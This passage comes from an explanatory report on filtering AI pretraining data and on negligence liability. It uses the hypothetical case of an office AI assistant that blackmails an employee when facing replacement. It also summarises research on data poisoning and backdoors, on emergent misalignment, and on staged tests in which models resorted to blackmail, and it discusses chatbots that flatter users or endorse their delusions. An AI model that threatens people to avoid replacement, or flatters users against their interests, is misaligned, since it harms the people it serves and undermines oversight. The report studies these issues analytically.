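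In June 2026, Stranisci's team audited the same list and three other filters (a list of slurs and two classifiers). The team ran them on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the sexual-word list flagged 76.8 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those mentioning people who are not transgender. It flagged 61.4 per cent of the sentences mentioning women and 47.3 per cent of those mentioning men.

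These figures do not show how much writing about each group a developer would lose, because they leave out the sentences that no filter flagged. The problem also lies mainly with the list of sexual words. It flagged 99.3 per cent of the sentences about Central Americans, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1 and 0.4 per cent of them. The list of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than other mentions. The audit is therefore good evidence against filtering with a list of sexual words, but weaker evidence against filtering in general.

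Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of those the filters had flagged. The team deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed, and two readers cannot represent everyone the text might affect, so this figure is not the filters' true error rate. But some mistakes were obvious, such as one classifier flagging a description of how doctors examine warts and all four filters passing an advertisement for cannabis sweets.

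Filters can also make a model less capable. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shayne Longpre and others, which found that removing toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects. Being worse at recognising toxicity would matter to a company that wanted a model to moderate a forum or spot threats in its employees' email.

Classifiers used to filter a corpus may pick up irrelevant patterns from their examples and change the corpus in ways that nobody intended. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) examines filters that score pages for quality, like the one used for Olmo 3. One such filter favoured short texts, apparently because its examples of good writing happened to be short. A developer that looked only at the finished model's test scores might never notice this.

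### What filters miss

Filters also let harmful text through. Stranisci's team took 257,210 sentences that all four filters had passed and ran them through three programs that companies use to screen chatbots' messages. Each program flagged thousands of sentences. Many of these involved privacy or copyright, which the filters were not designed to detect, but one program flagged 2,948 as toxic or demeaning. Some of those will be false alarms, because the students would have kept most of the sentences in their sample that the programs flagged.

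A few pages missed in cleaning can matter if someone planted them on purpose. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular cue. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on corpora of up to 260 billion tokens. Creating a backdoor took roughly the same number of planted documents regardless of the size of the corpus.

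A developer therefore cannot rely on a huge corpus to dilute planted text, and a filter that catches 99 per cent of that text may not be good enough. The finding is much weaker evidence about ordinary fiction, because an attacker writes every document to train the same behaviour, whereas stories about menacing computers vary in plot and are not written to train anything.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Anthropic has also reported that a model can become misaligned by training on well-behaved reasoning that a misaligned model wrote. This is a reason for developers to be careful when they use one model to rewrite text for another, although nobody has shown that the problem occurs with the rewriting methods described here.

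Developers might clean a corpus more effectively by looking for the text that would do the most damage to a particular model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful fine-tuning examples cause much more misconduct than others, and that attribution methods can help find them. But the worst examples for one model are not necessarily the worst for another, so a developer could not simply reuse a list made for a different model.

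*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes an attempt to predict misconduct from the data before training. Editing real post-training data based on these predictions often improved a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether the model behaved any better. Both studies dealt with fine-tuning, whose datasets are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus.

### What developers have disclosed

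Leading developers have published little about how they filter their corpora. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed documents from companies including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Several companies mentioned removing harmful content from pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, by what method or how they had checked the results. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he has not seen much on the subject from developers of open-source models either.

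Chen and colleagues explain how they built and compared Anthropic's filters, but they do not say whether the company used one on the training data for any model it released. In its 2026 post on removable knowledge, Anthropic writes that companies currently limit access to dangerous information by training models to refuse and by screening messages.

These disclosures are mostly about dangerous knowledge. On conduct, the most detailed public account from a leading company, by Kutasov and co-authors at Anthropic, describes adding documents and stories to Claude's training, not removing any. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the large developers look for text that might encourage threats or deception, or what they do when they find it.

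As a partial remedy, Maini and colleagues suggest that everyone who releases a dataset publish a "data safety report card" with the distribution of safety scores and the frequency of phrases from 14 categories of harmful content. A developer could publish such a card without releasing its corpus. The card would also need to cover stories and essays about AI, which may be harmless by ordinary standards and still affect how a model behaves.

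### Which precautions are worth taking

Good evidence supports filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data. A two-stage filter adds less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training, and filtering of this general kind has worked in separate experiments without measurable harm to other abilities. It has not been publicly tested on the largest models and does not replace later safeguards, but the extra computing is a poor reason not to try it.

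No filter aimed at conduct has comparable evidence behind it. Removing text about AI helped in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, but they think their keyword filter is probably unsuitable for commercial models. Adding good examples looks more promising, despite OpenAI's mixed results. Rewriting and tagging have worked well in one family of small models. A developer could reasonably try any of these, or decide after its own tests that post-training is a better use of its money.

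Other precautions may do harm. Keeping only the safest pages made Maini's models easier to misuse, and filtering by a list of sexual words removes legitimate writing by and about people who are already treated badly on the web. O'Brien's team also tried adding documents with false information about biological threats, but these did no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the weapons-related questions.

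Because such surprises are common, the most useful precaution may be to test a cleaning method before relying on it. A developer can read samples of what its filter removes and keeps, train small models on the filtered and unfiltered corpus, and compare them before and after post-training. These tests cost little compared with training a commercial model. They would not guarantee that the office assistant behaves well, but the developer would have results to show the employee when she asked what it had done.

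## Reasonable care in assembling training data

A developer's records of how it tested its filters would also matter if the employee sued for negligence. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, breaks such a claim into duty, breach, causation and injury. The employee must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was less careful than the law required, that this caused her harm, and that courts compensate harm of that kind. She must prove that each is more likely than not.

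The injury is her psychiatric illness and the wages she lost because of it. But if a court decided that the developer owed her no duty, it would not need to consider the injury or whether different training data would have prevented it.

### A duty to strangers

The employee can have a claim against the developer even though she has no contract with it and may not know its name, just as a pedestrian can have a claim against a driver she has never met. According to Choi, American courts now treat duty as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and in most cases nobody disputes it. He adds that some courts might find no duty to distant victims whom a developer could not have had in mind when it released a model. That exception is unlikely to cover someone whose office uses the assistant.

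The type of harm is a bigger obstacle. The general duty covers bodily injury and damage to property. Courts often reject claims for emotional distress without physical impact or symptoms, although Choi says they have become less strict. They also tend to reject claims for purely financial losses, such as lost profits, because these are hard to measure and could expose defendants to almost unlimited liability. Plaintiffs can recover lost wages that result from a physical injury, so the employee's claim for wages depends on whether the court classifies her illness as a physical injury. Some scholars think this emphasis on physical injury reflects a historical bias towards the kinds of claims that men brought.

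Ramakrishnan calls the resulting gap the "remedial black-hole problem". In one of his examples, a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer. In another, a model has highly sexualised conversations with a child, who suffers severe distress. A person who did these things could be sued for deliberate wrongdoing, but a model is not a legal person, and the developer did not intend the harm. Under existing rules the developer also has no duty to guard against these losses, so the victims get nothing.

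Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release artificial agents whose actions would be crimes or deliberate civil wrongs if they were legal persons. Alternatively, courts could extend the duty to models whose behaviour violates clear expectations of safety. Either version should help the employee, because it is blackmail to threaten to expose someone's private correspondence unless she does as she is told. The duty would not cover a rude email from the assistant, even though it might have upset her just as much.

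This limit partly addresses the worry about unlimited liability, since judges would be working with wrongs that the law already defines. The limit is harder to apply when the wrong depends on a state of mind. An assistant that gives a customer a false delivery date has committed something like fraud, rather than a mistake, only if it "knew" the date was false. A court would have to decide what knowledge means for a model, or rely on outward behaviour. The blackmail email is an easier case because the threat and the demand are in the text.

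Even if courts adopted the proposal, the employee would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

### What a developer could have foreseen

In a negligence claim, foreseeability can determine whether a developer owed a duty and which risks a careful developer would have guarded against. It also affects "proximate cause", the rule that defendants aren't liable for consequences too remote from what they did.

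The employee does not have to show that anyone predicted an email about a Friday replacement. As Choi explains, the precise way an injury happens does not matter if the defendant should have foreseen its general nature. A landlord who leaves a staircase unlit is liable when a tenant falls, even if nobody could have guessed that she would be carrying a cake. The description of the foreseeable harm must still be specific enough to guide precautions, and "the assistant might cause harm" is too general to do that.

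Choi is not persuaded by the argument that an unpredictable model is an independent actor that breaks the link between developer and injury. If the model was that unpredictable, the developer probably acted carelessly by releasing it without proper controls. He thinks a developer has a better argument when someone else has retrained the model and substantially changed its behaviour. But Maini and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on school mathematics could weaken a model's safeguards, so some of these changes are foreseeable.

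What the developer should have foreseen also depends on when it acted. Developers have known for years that models can pick up abusive language from web text. Before 2025, they had also read plenty of speculation about scheming machines, but there was little evidence that an AI office assistant might blackmail someone.

Anthropic's blackmail tests in June 2025 changed that. But they did not establish that pretraining data caused the blackmail, so a developer could reasonably have responded with more safety training and left its web text unchanged.

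Experimental evidence about the corpus then began to appear in December 2025, so a developer assembling a corpus now could not credibly claim to be unaware of the idea.

A developer may know about a risk without knowing how to reduce it. Choi writes that a reasonable developer must know the techniques in common use but need not adopt cutting-edge research, especially before it is well established in practice. Nobody has yet shown that changing the corpus makes a commercial agent less likely to threaten people in real use. A court would therefore probably not fault a developer in 2026 simply for leaving stories about evil AI in its corpus. The court could more easily fault a developer that gave its model an email account without testing how the model behaved when facing replacement.

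Courts judge people by what they should have known when they acted, and a developer makes decisions at several points. A developer that chose its web text in 2024 might have been careful by that year's standards, but if it released the resulting model as an office agent in late 2026, a court would judge the release by what developers knew by then.

### The position in England and Wales

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a group of judges, lawyers and academics that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology. In July 2026 it issued *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, which covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement doesn't bind courts, but Whittaker (2026), one of the experts who supported the drafters, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited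 the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets.

Two of the taskforce's conclusions seem to conflict. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses". But Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable when an AI system acting autonomously causes harm, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

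The two can be reconciled, because one is about how customers use a model and the other is about what the model does. If the developer advertised its model for managing office email, the freight company's use was foreseeable. Blackmail by the model was foreseeable after June 2025. The developer would have a better defence if it had sold the model for translating manuals and the freight company had connected it to an inbox. "Insufficiently tested" makes most sense if it refers to testing by whoever chose the use, because otherwise a developer could avoid a duty by not testing its own model.

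The taskforce is more protective of developers when somebody misuses a model. It compares the developer to a knife manufacturer who knows that some buyers will commit crimes with its knives. A developer might still be liable for creating a "source of danger" if it knew what its model could do when misused and provided no suitable safeguards, but the taskforce expects such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage. In any case, nobody misused the freight company's assistant, so the developer could not rely on this protection.

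The statement also gives developers a reason to keep records of their data. If a company's failure to keep records makes it harder to establish what happened, a court may draw inferences in the claimant's favour. The court might therefore be more willing to accept the employee's account of the data mixture or filter settings if the developer kept no record of them.

The taskforce thinks a company may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has issued updates to deal with risks. This seems to discourage developers from fixing their models. A&O Shearman expects the effect to be small, because a company that left a known problem unfixed would be more likely to cause an injury, and would look careless if a court found that it owed a duty anyway.

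### Comparing costs and risks

Once there is a duty, the court has to decide how much care was enough. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that whether the owner should have kept someone aboard depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if one happened (L), and the burden of preventing it (B). Failing to take a precaution is careless if

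B < P × L.

For a precaution that reduces a risk without eliminating it, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability.

As an example with invented figures, suppose that 100,000 offices use assistants built on the developer's model for a year. Without further precautions, 40 of the assistants will send a threat that makes someone ill, each causing an average loss of $50,000. The expected loss is $2 million, or $20 per office. As a precaution, the developer could either add documents about well-behaved AI during midtraining or remove sinister stories about AI and repeat pretraining.

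| Precaution | Burden | Threats prevented | Loss prevented | Careless to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add good examples in midtraining | $300,000 | 10 | $500,000 | Yes |
| Remove stories and repeat pretraining | $30 million | 20 | $1 million | No |

The employee should therefore complain about the missing documents and not about the failure to retrain, even though retraining would have prevented more threats.

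The burden of filtering depends heavily on when the developer does it. If a filter as cheap as the one O'Brien and colleagues built could remove the stories before pretraining began, filtering might cost $300,000 instead of $30 million, and the developer would be careless not to do it. This assumes the filter would prevent 20 threats, which is doubtful.

The case for adding good examples is also fragile. If there were only an even chance that they would affect this model, the expected saving would fall to $250,000, less than the examples cost. A developer might conclude from the Tice team's results that the documents were worth adding, or from OpenAI's results on agents that they were not. Side effects also count as part of the burden. The Tice team's good examples slightly lowered the models' scores on standard tests. If the equivalent loss of quality cost this developer's customers more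 than $200,000, leaving out the documents would no longer be careless.

By the same calculation, the threats alone would not justify having someone at the freight company approve the assistant's emails. If approval takes ten minutes a day at $30 an hour, it costs $1,250 over 250 working days, far more than the $20 expected loss from threats. Approval would also catch wrong prices and confidential attachments, and a court should count those benefits. The developer's documents save $5 per office and cost only $3, because one change protects all 100,000 offices. This is a good reason to expect the developer to deal with rare dangers that come from the model itself.

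The formula is usually hard to apply in real cases. Nobody knows how often office assistants make threats, and someone has to put a price on an illness. Juries also usually decide what was reasonable without calculating anything. If courts do not compensate emotional harm, a developer interested only in its own legal costs will treat the loss as zero, however ill people become. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would give the developer a reason to include that loss.

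### "Everyone trains on Common Crawl"

In negligence law, an industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the matter. A developer could therefore point out that it used the same web text as everybody else, but a court could still find it careless. The classic case is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost barges full of coal in a storm off New Jersey. Working radios would have brought them the weather forecast, but most tug companies did not supply radios. Hand held that the owner should have provided them anyway, since an entire industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Choi applies the same principle to AI.

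Stanford Law School's post *The Foundry Problem* anticipates the defence that Common Crawl may be the only source large enough. It argues that a developer can still be careless by using it without checking where the data came from, looking for anomalies and reviewing its quality. This argument works well against a developer that trained on a raw crawl, but less well against one that filtered its text, as the makers of Olmo 3 did.

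The employee would probably make the narrower complaint that the developer removed spam and duplicates but never looked for text that might teach a model to threaten people. Industry custom gives the developer some support, because there is little sign that other companies were looking for such text either. That support is weak, because the relevant experiments are recent and the leading companies disclose so little about their filters that it is hard to establish what the custom is.

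Choi suggests that custom might deserve more weight. Courts usually judge doctors and lawyers by the accepted practices of their profession, and a practitioner who follows a respectable minority approach is not negligent just because most colleagues disagree. He thinks this standard may suit AI development, where methods change quickly and experts have not agreed on the best ones. A court applying it would accept both a developer that added good examples to its corpus and one that relied on post-training, if each approach had an established following. Experts would have to explain the industry's practices in court, which would make those practices more public. Judges could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices.

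The comparison with doctors is less convincing for people like the employee. A patient usually chooses a doctor and can ask about the treatment, but the employee did not choose the developer. If developers' customs determined how much risk they may impose on strangers, the industry would have too much control over its own standard. The ordinary standard of reasonable care seems fairer, with custom as one piece of evidence.

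### Judging the people who built the model

Choi argues more broadly that the law should focus more on the people who design, train and test AI systems. Some regulations depend on technical features, such as how much computing power a developer used, and product liability focuses on whether the product was unsafe. He thinks both make it easier for engineers to distance themselves from the harm they cause. In a negligence case, the employee's lawyers could ask who chose the filters, what instructions those people had, and whether anyone read a sample of the results.

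The standard of care varies with the job. Choi suggests that courts might expect a model builder to have the knowledge of someone with a doctorate in machine learning, but an analyst who cleans training data to have only that of a school or college graduate. This could be awkward for pretraining data, because the people who work most closely with the text would have to meet the lower standard. If they missed something only a specialist would recognise, the real mistake may have been a manager's decision not to involve one.

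Employers generally have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work. Choi warns that AI companies might try to avoid this liability by hiring independent contractors to compile and clean their datasets. The employee could still argue that the company itself was careless in what it asked the contractors to check. Even where software calculates the data mixture, people chose the tests that guided it, so a court could ask whether they did so with reasonable care.

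### Rewarding documented precautions

*The Foundry Problem* contains the fullest proposal for negligence liability specifically for pretraining. It relies on negligent entrustment, the doctrine under which someone who lends a car to a friend he knows is drunk can be liable for the crash. By analogy, a developer that trains a model on unvetted web text has carelessly "entrusted" the training process with dangerous data.

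The analogy with lending a car doesn't work very well. The lender is careless because another person is likely to misuse the car, but a training program cannot misuse data in that sense, since it does exactly what the developer set it up to do. The proposal cites section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which covers conduct that is careless because it gives someone else an opportunity to behave badly. Ramakrishnan quotes a comment on that section explaining that courts are cautious about such claims when the defendant was carrying on an ordinary business. For example, they have held that car dealers need not check whether customers have driving licences.

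Section 19 fits better when someone has planted text in the corpus to create a backdoor, because the developer has then failed to stop a wrongdoer. Entrustment could also apply when a developer supplies a dangerous model to a customer it has reason to distrust. For ordinary web text, the employee does not need the doctrine, because she can argue that the developer assembled its corpus carelessly.

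The other half of the proposal is a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it takes certain precautions. These come from the AI Data Stewardship Framework, an existing list of controls. To qualify, a developer would have to keep an inventory of its data, review licences before using the data, monitor for anomalies, guard against poisoning, and be able to remove the influence of particular training examples. It would also need board oversight, a plan for data incidents, and testers of its own who try to attack the pretraining process.

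The developer would also give its customers a certificate describing which biases it had looked for, whether the model revealed private data, and what the developer had done about any problems. The post compares the certificate to the safety sheet that comes with a hazardous chemical. It would help companies that buy a model without seeing its corpus.

Courts would presume that a developer that followed the controls had not been negligent about defects arising in pretraining. A claimant could overcome this presumption by showing that the developer knew of a specific risk and failed to put in place or maintain one of the controls meant to address it.

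The presumption matters only if it restricts how the employee can prove her case. A claimant in negligence already has to prove carelessness, and according to Choi, compliance with a good official standard would already be persuasive evidence of reasonable care, though not automatic proof. The three requirements might restrict her, because the controls are mostly about poisoning, privacy, licensing and bias. If none of them was meant to stop a model learning to threaten people, she could not show that the developer had neglected the relevant one. The developer would then be best protected from liability for the risks that the framework's designers had overlooked.

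The requirement that the developer knew of the risk has a similar problem. A developer that never tested its model for blackmail could say that it did not know of any specific risk, while a competitor that did test would have created evidence against itself. Under ordinary negligence law, it is enough that the developer should have known.

Following the controls also might not make a model safer. A company could perfectly document a filter like Anthropic's most elaborate one for text about weapons, which backfired. It is also hard to write a standard for when a corpus is clean enough. Choi notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its AI risk framework, leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges a lack of agreement on reliable ways to measure risk.

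*Liability rules and standards*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), records that few commenters on AI accountability discussed safe harbours, and that some of those who did doubted they were appropriate for AI companies. There is still a reasonable argument for some kind of reward. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since anything they find may help a claimant. A safe harbour could counteract this if it required developers to test how the finished model behaves, including when it faces replacement, and to disclose the results. Claimants should still be able to show that the developer ignored a risk that any careful company would have noticed, whether or not it was on the list.

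## Proving fault when no faulty decision can be found

The freight company's employee has the threatening email, but most of the evidence about whether the developer was careless is in the developer's files. Even those files may not reveal an obvious mistake. Hundreds of people may have made choices about the training text that each looked reasonable, and the tendency to make threats may have come from all those choices together. The employee has to prove breach, meaning the developer took less care than it should have. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that a claimant can fail to do this even when it seems that the developer must have made some mistake.

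In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) argues that human decisions lie behind everything a model does, since people choose its training objective, its data and its uses. This is a good answer to a developer that blames the model, but it does not establish the breach the employee must prove, because the decision to train on web text was not necessarily careless. Hilbert recognises this difficulty and calls it the "opacity burden of proof". If a health chatbot gives dangerous advice, for example, several companies' choices may have contributed, but nobody can trace the advice to a particular setting.

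Records from after the model's release may be incomplete too. Piernot explains in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version or configuration that produced a particular result. The freight company might not know which version of the model wrote the email.

The employee may also struggle to find an expert witness. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them. Groups that test models depend on the developers for access.

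Ramakrishnan expects that when a model behaves outrageously, a claimant will usually find evidence of carelessness if she looks long enough. The claimant does not need to explain the model's weights, because courts can examine a developer's policies and release decisions, as they do with car manufacturers. In a lawsuit over the suicide of teenager Adam Raine, his family's lawyers allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan worries that the search for such evidence is slow and expensive, so claimants may accept low settlements or never sue.

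### Two burdens of proof

"Burden of proof" can mean two things. The burden of production is the requirement to offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in a party's favour. If a claimant does not meet it, the judge ends the case before the jury decides. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the jury finds the evidence evenly balanced, and it normally rests on the claimant.

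If the email is the employee's only evidence of carelessness, the judge might well dismiss her claim under the ordinary rules. If the law treated the email as enough to meet her burden of production, the jury would decide the claim, but she would still have to persuade it. If the law also moved the burden of persuasion to the developer, an undecided jury would have to find that the developer had been careless.

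*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes shifting both burdens of proof to the developer in disputes over whether it trained its model on tainted data, because only the developer has the records. Similarly, American patent law can already require a company accused of copying a patented manufacturing process to prove that it made its product another way.

The employee could make the same argument about records of filters and data mixtures, but it would be weaker, because a developer can often look up where its data came from but cannot determine from its records whether it took enough care.

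### When the accident is the evidence

Negligence law allows some claimants to rely on the accident itself as evidence of fault. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say who had mishandled it, but the court reasoned that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this principle *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2020) applies it to robots and argues that a claimant can prove fault from the circumstances without finding a faulty line of code.

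One version of the rule requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, which fits language models badly. The developer made the assistant's weights, but the freight company wrote the assistant's instructions and connected it to the inbox. If the developer had released the weights openly, the developer would have had no control over the assistant. Even in a closed release, a careful developer controls its model as much as a careless one does, so control is little help in telling them apart.

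A newer version, in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, covers the kinds of accident that usually happen "as a result of the negligence" of people or companies like the defendant. The employee would not have to prove exclusive control, but would have to say what ordinarily causes an AI system to threaten someone. People have far less experience with office assistants that send email than with falling barrels. Ramakrishnan thinks this version is the better starting point but that courts need a more specific rule.

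### The behavioural malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan proposes that showing that a model clearly malfunctioned should be enough to meet a claimant's burden of production on breach. The jury could then find the developer careless without an expert witness or any further evidence of carelessness, but it would not have to. A stronger version would also shift the burden of persuasion to the developer. Many American states already have a similar rule for defective products.

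The reasoning is that a clear malfunction usually indicates that the developer either did not take a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk, or knew about the risk and released the model anyway.

Courts could define a malfunction by the same tests as Ramakrishnan's proposed duty of care, asking whether the behaviour would be a crime or deliberate civil wrong if a human did it, or whether it violates a clear safety expectation. They could also ask whether the model did something its developer specifically intended it not to do. He would accept leaving "malfunction" undefined at first, as courts did with "defect" in early product liability cases.

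The email is a malfunction under all these definitions. It is blackmail, and nobody expects an office assistant to threaten the staff. If the developer said it never wanted a model that threatens people, that would help prove the malfunction.

Legislators have already used the comparison with human crimes. Ramakrishnan cites a Californian law on advanced AI whose definition of catastrophic risk includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be extortion if a human did it. That law would not help the employee, because one threatening email is not a catastrophe, but it suggests the comparison is workable.

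The doctrine would be particularly useful for behaviour inherited from a corpus, because the employee would not have to say where the tendency came from. An accidental reward and a gap in safety training would both support her claim. The inference would be much weaker if the freight company had told the assistant to frighten people, since the email would then be little evidence that the developer had been careless.

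She would still have to prove causation, which could be difficult because a jury that has not identified the careless act cannot easily judge what would have happened without it. But under the wording of the *Restatement*, if such threats ordinarily happen "as a result of" negligence, the email is evidence both that the developer was careless and that its carelessness led to the threat. If a court insisted on separate proof of causation, she would have to return to comparing alternative corpora.

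### How much a malfunction proves

A careful developer can still produce a model that threatens people. The more that care reduces this risk, the more strongly the email suggests carelessness.

Suppose 40 of every 100,000 assistants from careless developers send a harmful threat in a year. The table shows what percentage of all threats would come from careless developers' assistants, depending on how well precautions work and how common carelessness is.

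| Threats per 100,000 assistants from careful developers | Half of assistants come from careless developers | One in five comes from a careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57 | 25 |
| 10 | 80 | 50 |
| 1 | 98 | 91 |

The email is weak evidence if precautions prevent only a quarter of threats, as in the first row, but strong evidence if they prevent nearly all threats, even when most developers are careful.

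Nobody knows the real figures, but they have probably changed. Models from several leading companies resorted to blackmail in staged tests in mid-2025, so a threat was then weak evidence that a particular developer had been careless by the standards of the time. The perfect scores of Anthropic's newer models suggest that precautions can make a large difference, although test scores don't measure how often models make threats in real offices. As effective precautions become common, a threat becomes better evidence that the developer did not use them.

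This favours the weaker version of the doctrine for now. The employee would get her case to the jury, and the developer could present its tests and filters in reply. Requiring developers to prove they took care would be fairer once it is clear that careful developers rarely have this problem.

Flattery is much harder to classify than blackmail. Praising a poor business plan is not a crime, and people disagree about how frank a chatbot should be. But Ramakrishnan thinks a chatbot has clearly malfunctioned if it tells a psychotic man he is right to think his mother wants to kill him.

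Many conversations fall between the two. Hilbert cites research in which ChatGPT endorsed delusions in 30 per cent of its messages to users who endorsed them in 15 per cent of theirs. A jury would have to decide when such agreement became a malfunction.

A court might try to judge fault statistically, by asking whether a model flatters people more than is normal. Ramakrishnan identifies two problems with such baselines when discussing a different proposal, which would treat models themselves as negligent. If most doctors come to rely on the same diagnostic model, comparing its error rate with theirs will always clear it. And for a general-purpose assistant, it is unclear whether to compare it with models that have the same design, use as much computing, or do the same job. A third problem is that most models may share a habit learned from web text, which would make it look normal.

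People harmed by borderline behaviour will therefore probably need ordinary evidence of carelessness, such as a memo showing that the developer knew its training rewarded flattery. This limit seems acceptable, since mild flattery is weak evidence that anyone was careless.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) instead makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, even without proof that they were careless. A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier.

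Under Article 9, a claimant with enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and consider the need to protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when a corpus contains billions of documents. The employee would learn more from a summary of the developer's filter tests than from the corpus.

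Under Article 10, courts presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires. They also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

The third resembles Ramakrishnan's doctrine but helps the claimant more. His weaker version allows a jury to infer carelessness, whereas a European court must presume a defect unless the defendant disproves it. If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

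A further presumption applies if, even after disclosure, the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causation, for example because of technical or scientific complexity. The court must then presume the defect or causation, provided she shows that it is likely. This rule makes most sense in countries where courts normally demand more than a bare probability, since showing that something is likely would otherwise be much the same as proving it. The articles do not define "likely" or "excessive difficulties", so much will depend on the judges.

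The main advantage for the employee is that she has to prove a causal link between the defect and the damage. If the defect is the assistant's tendency to threaten people, she must show that this tendency caused her illness, but she does not have to trace the tendency back to the corpus.

The Court of Justice of the European Union had already made defects easier to prove. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 case about pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate. The court held that a patient's device could count as defective without proof that it was itself faulty. In a 2017 case about a vaccine, it allowed national courts to infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. The reasoning in the pacemaker case applies well to language models, because all customers using the same version use the same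 weights.

The European Union rules are less effective against a developer that never looked for a problem, because Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A developer that never tested its model for blackmail would have no results to hand over. It is unclear whether a court could treat the lack of results as a failure to disclose.

The rules also apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write them into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that many have been slow to do so.

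Negligence claims remain subject to each country's own rules. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have addressed claimants' problems of proof more widely, but the EU never adopted it, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) notes. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps left by its withdrawal. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

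Hilbert recommends a similar presumption for American courts. When an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, the company would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. The second requirement could be very hard to meet for pretraining data, because there is nearly always another data mixture that might have reduced a particular risk slightly. Few developers could meet it unless courts considered only alternatives that were reasonable.

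### When research becomes evidence

Making it easier to prove fault could leave the public less well informed. Claimants who must show carelessness have a reason to search a company's files, and lawsuits against car manufacturers have sometimes led to recalls. Ramakrishnan accepts that his doctrine would weaken this incentive somewhat, but he thinks it is unfair to make someone with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits other people. Claimants would also keep looking for evidence of serious misconduct, because it tends to increase damages.

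The effect on developers is more worrying, since a test that reveals blackmail is also evidence against the company that ran it. If the company then releases the model without fixing the problem, it may have to pay punitive damages on top of compensation. Manufacturers of other dangerous products also have reasons not to test them, but regulators often require it. Ramakrishnan considers the problem worse for AI because it has no comparable regulation and society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks.

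Research into where a behaviour came from is especially useful to claimants. If the freight company's assistant ran on an early version of Claude, the employee's lawyers could use Anthropic's published account of Claude's blackmail to argue that Anthropic should have foreseen the threat and could have prevented it. If the assistant ran on a competitor's model, they could use the same account to show that the competitor should have known about the danger, but they would have much less evidence about that model.

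The malfunction doctrine would reduce developers' incentive to remain ignorant of how their models behave. A developer that had never tested its model could not have the case dismissed because the claimant lacked evidence of carelessness, and it would have little to show the jury in its defence. In the stronger version, where the developer must prove that it took care, test records would be almost essential. But the same records could help the claimant prove causation or obtain punitive damages.

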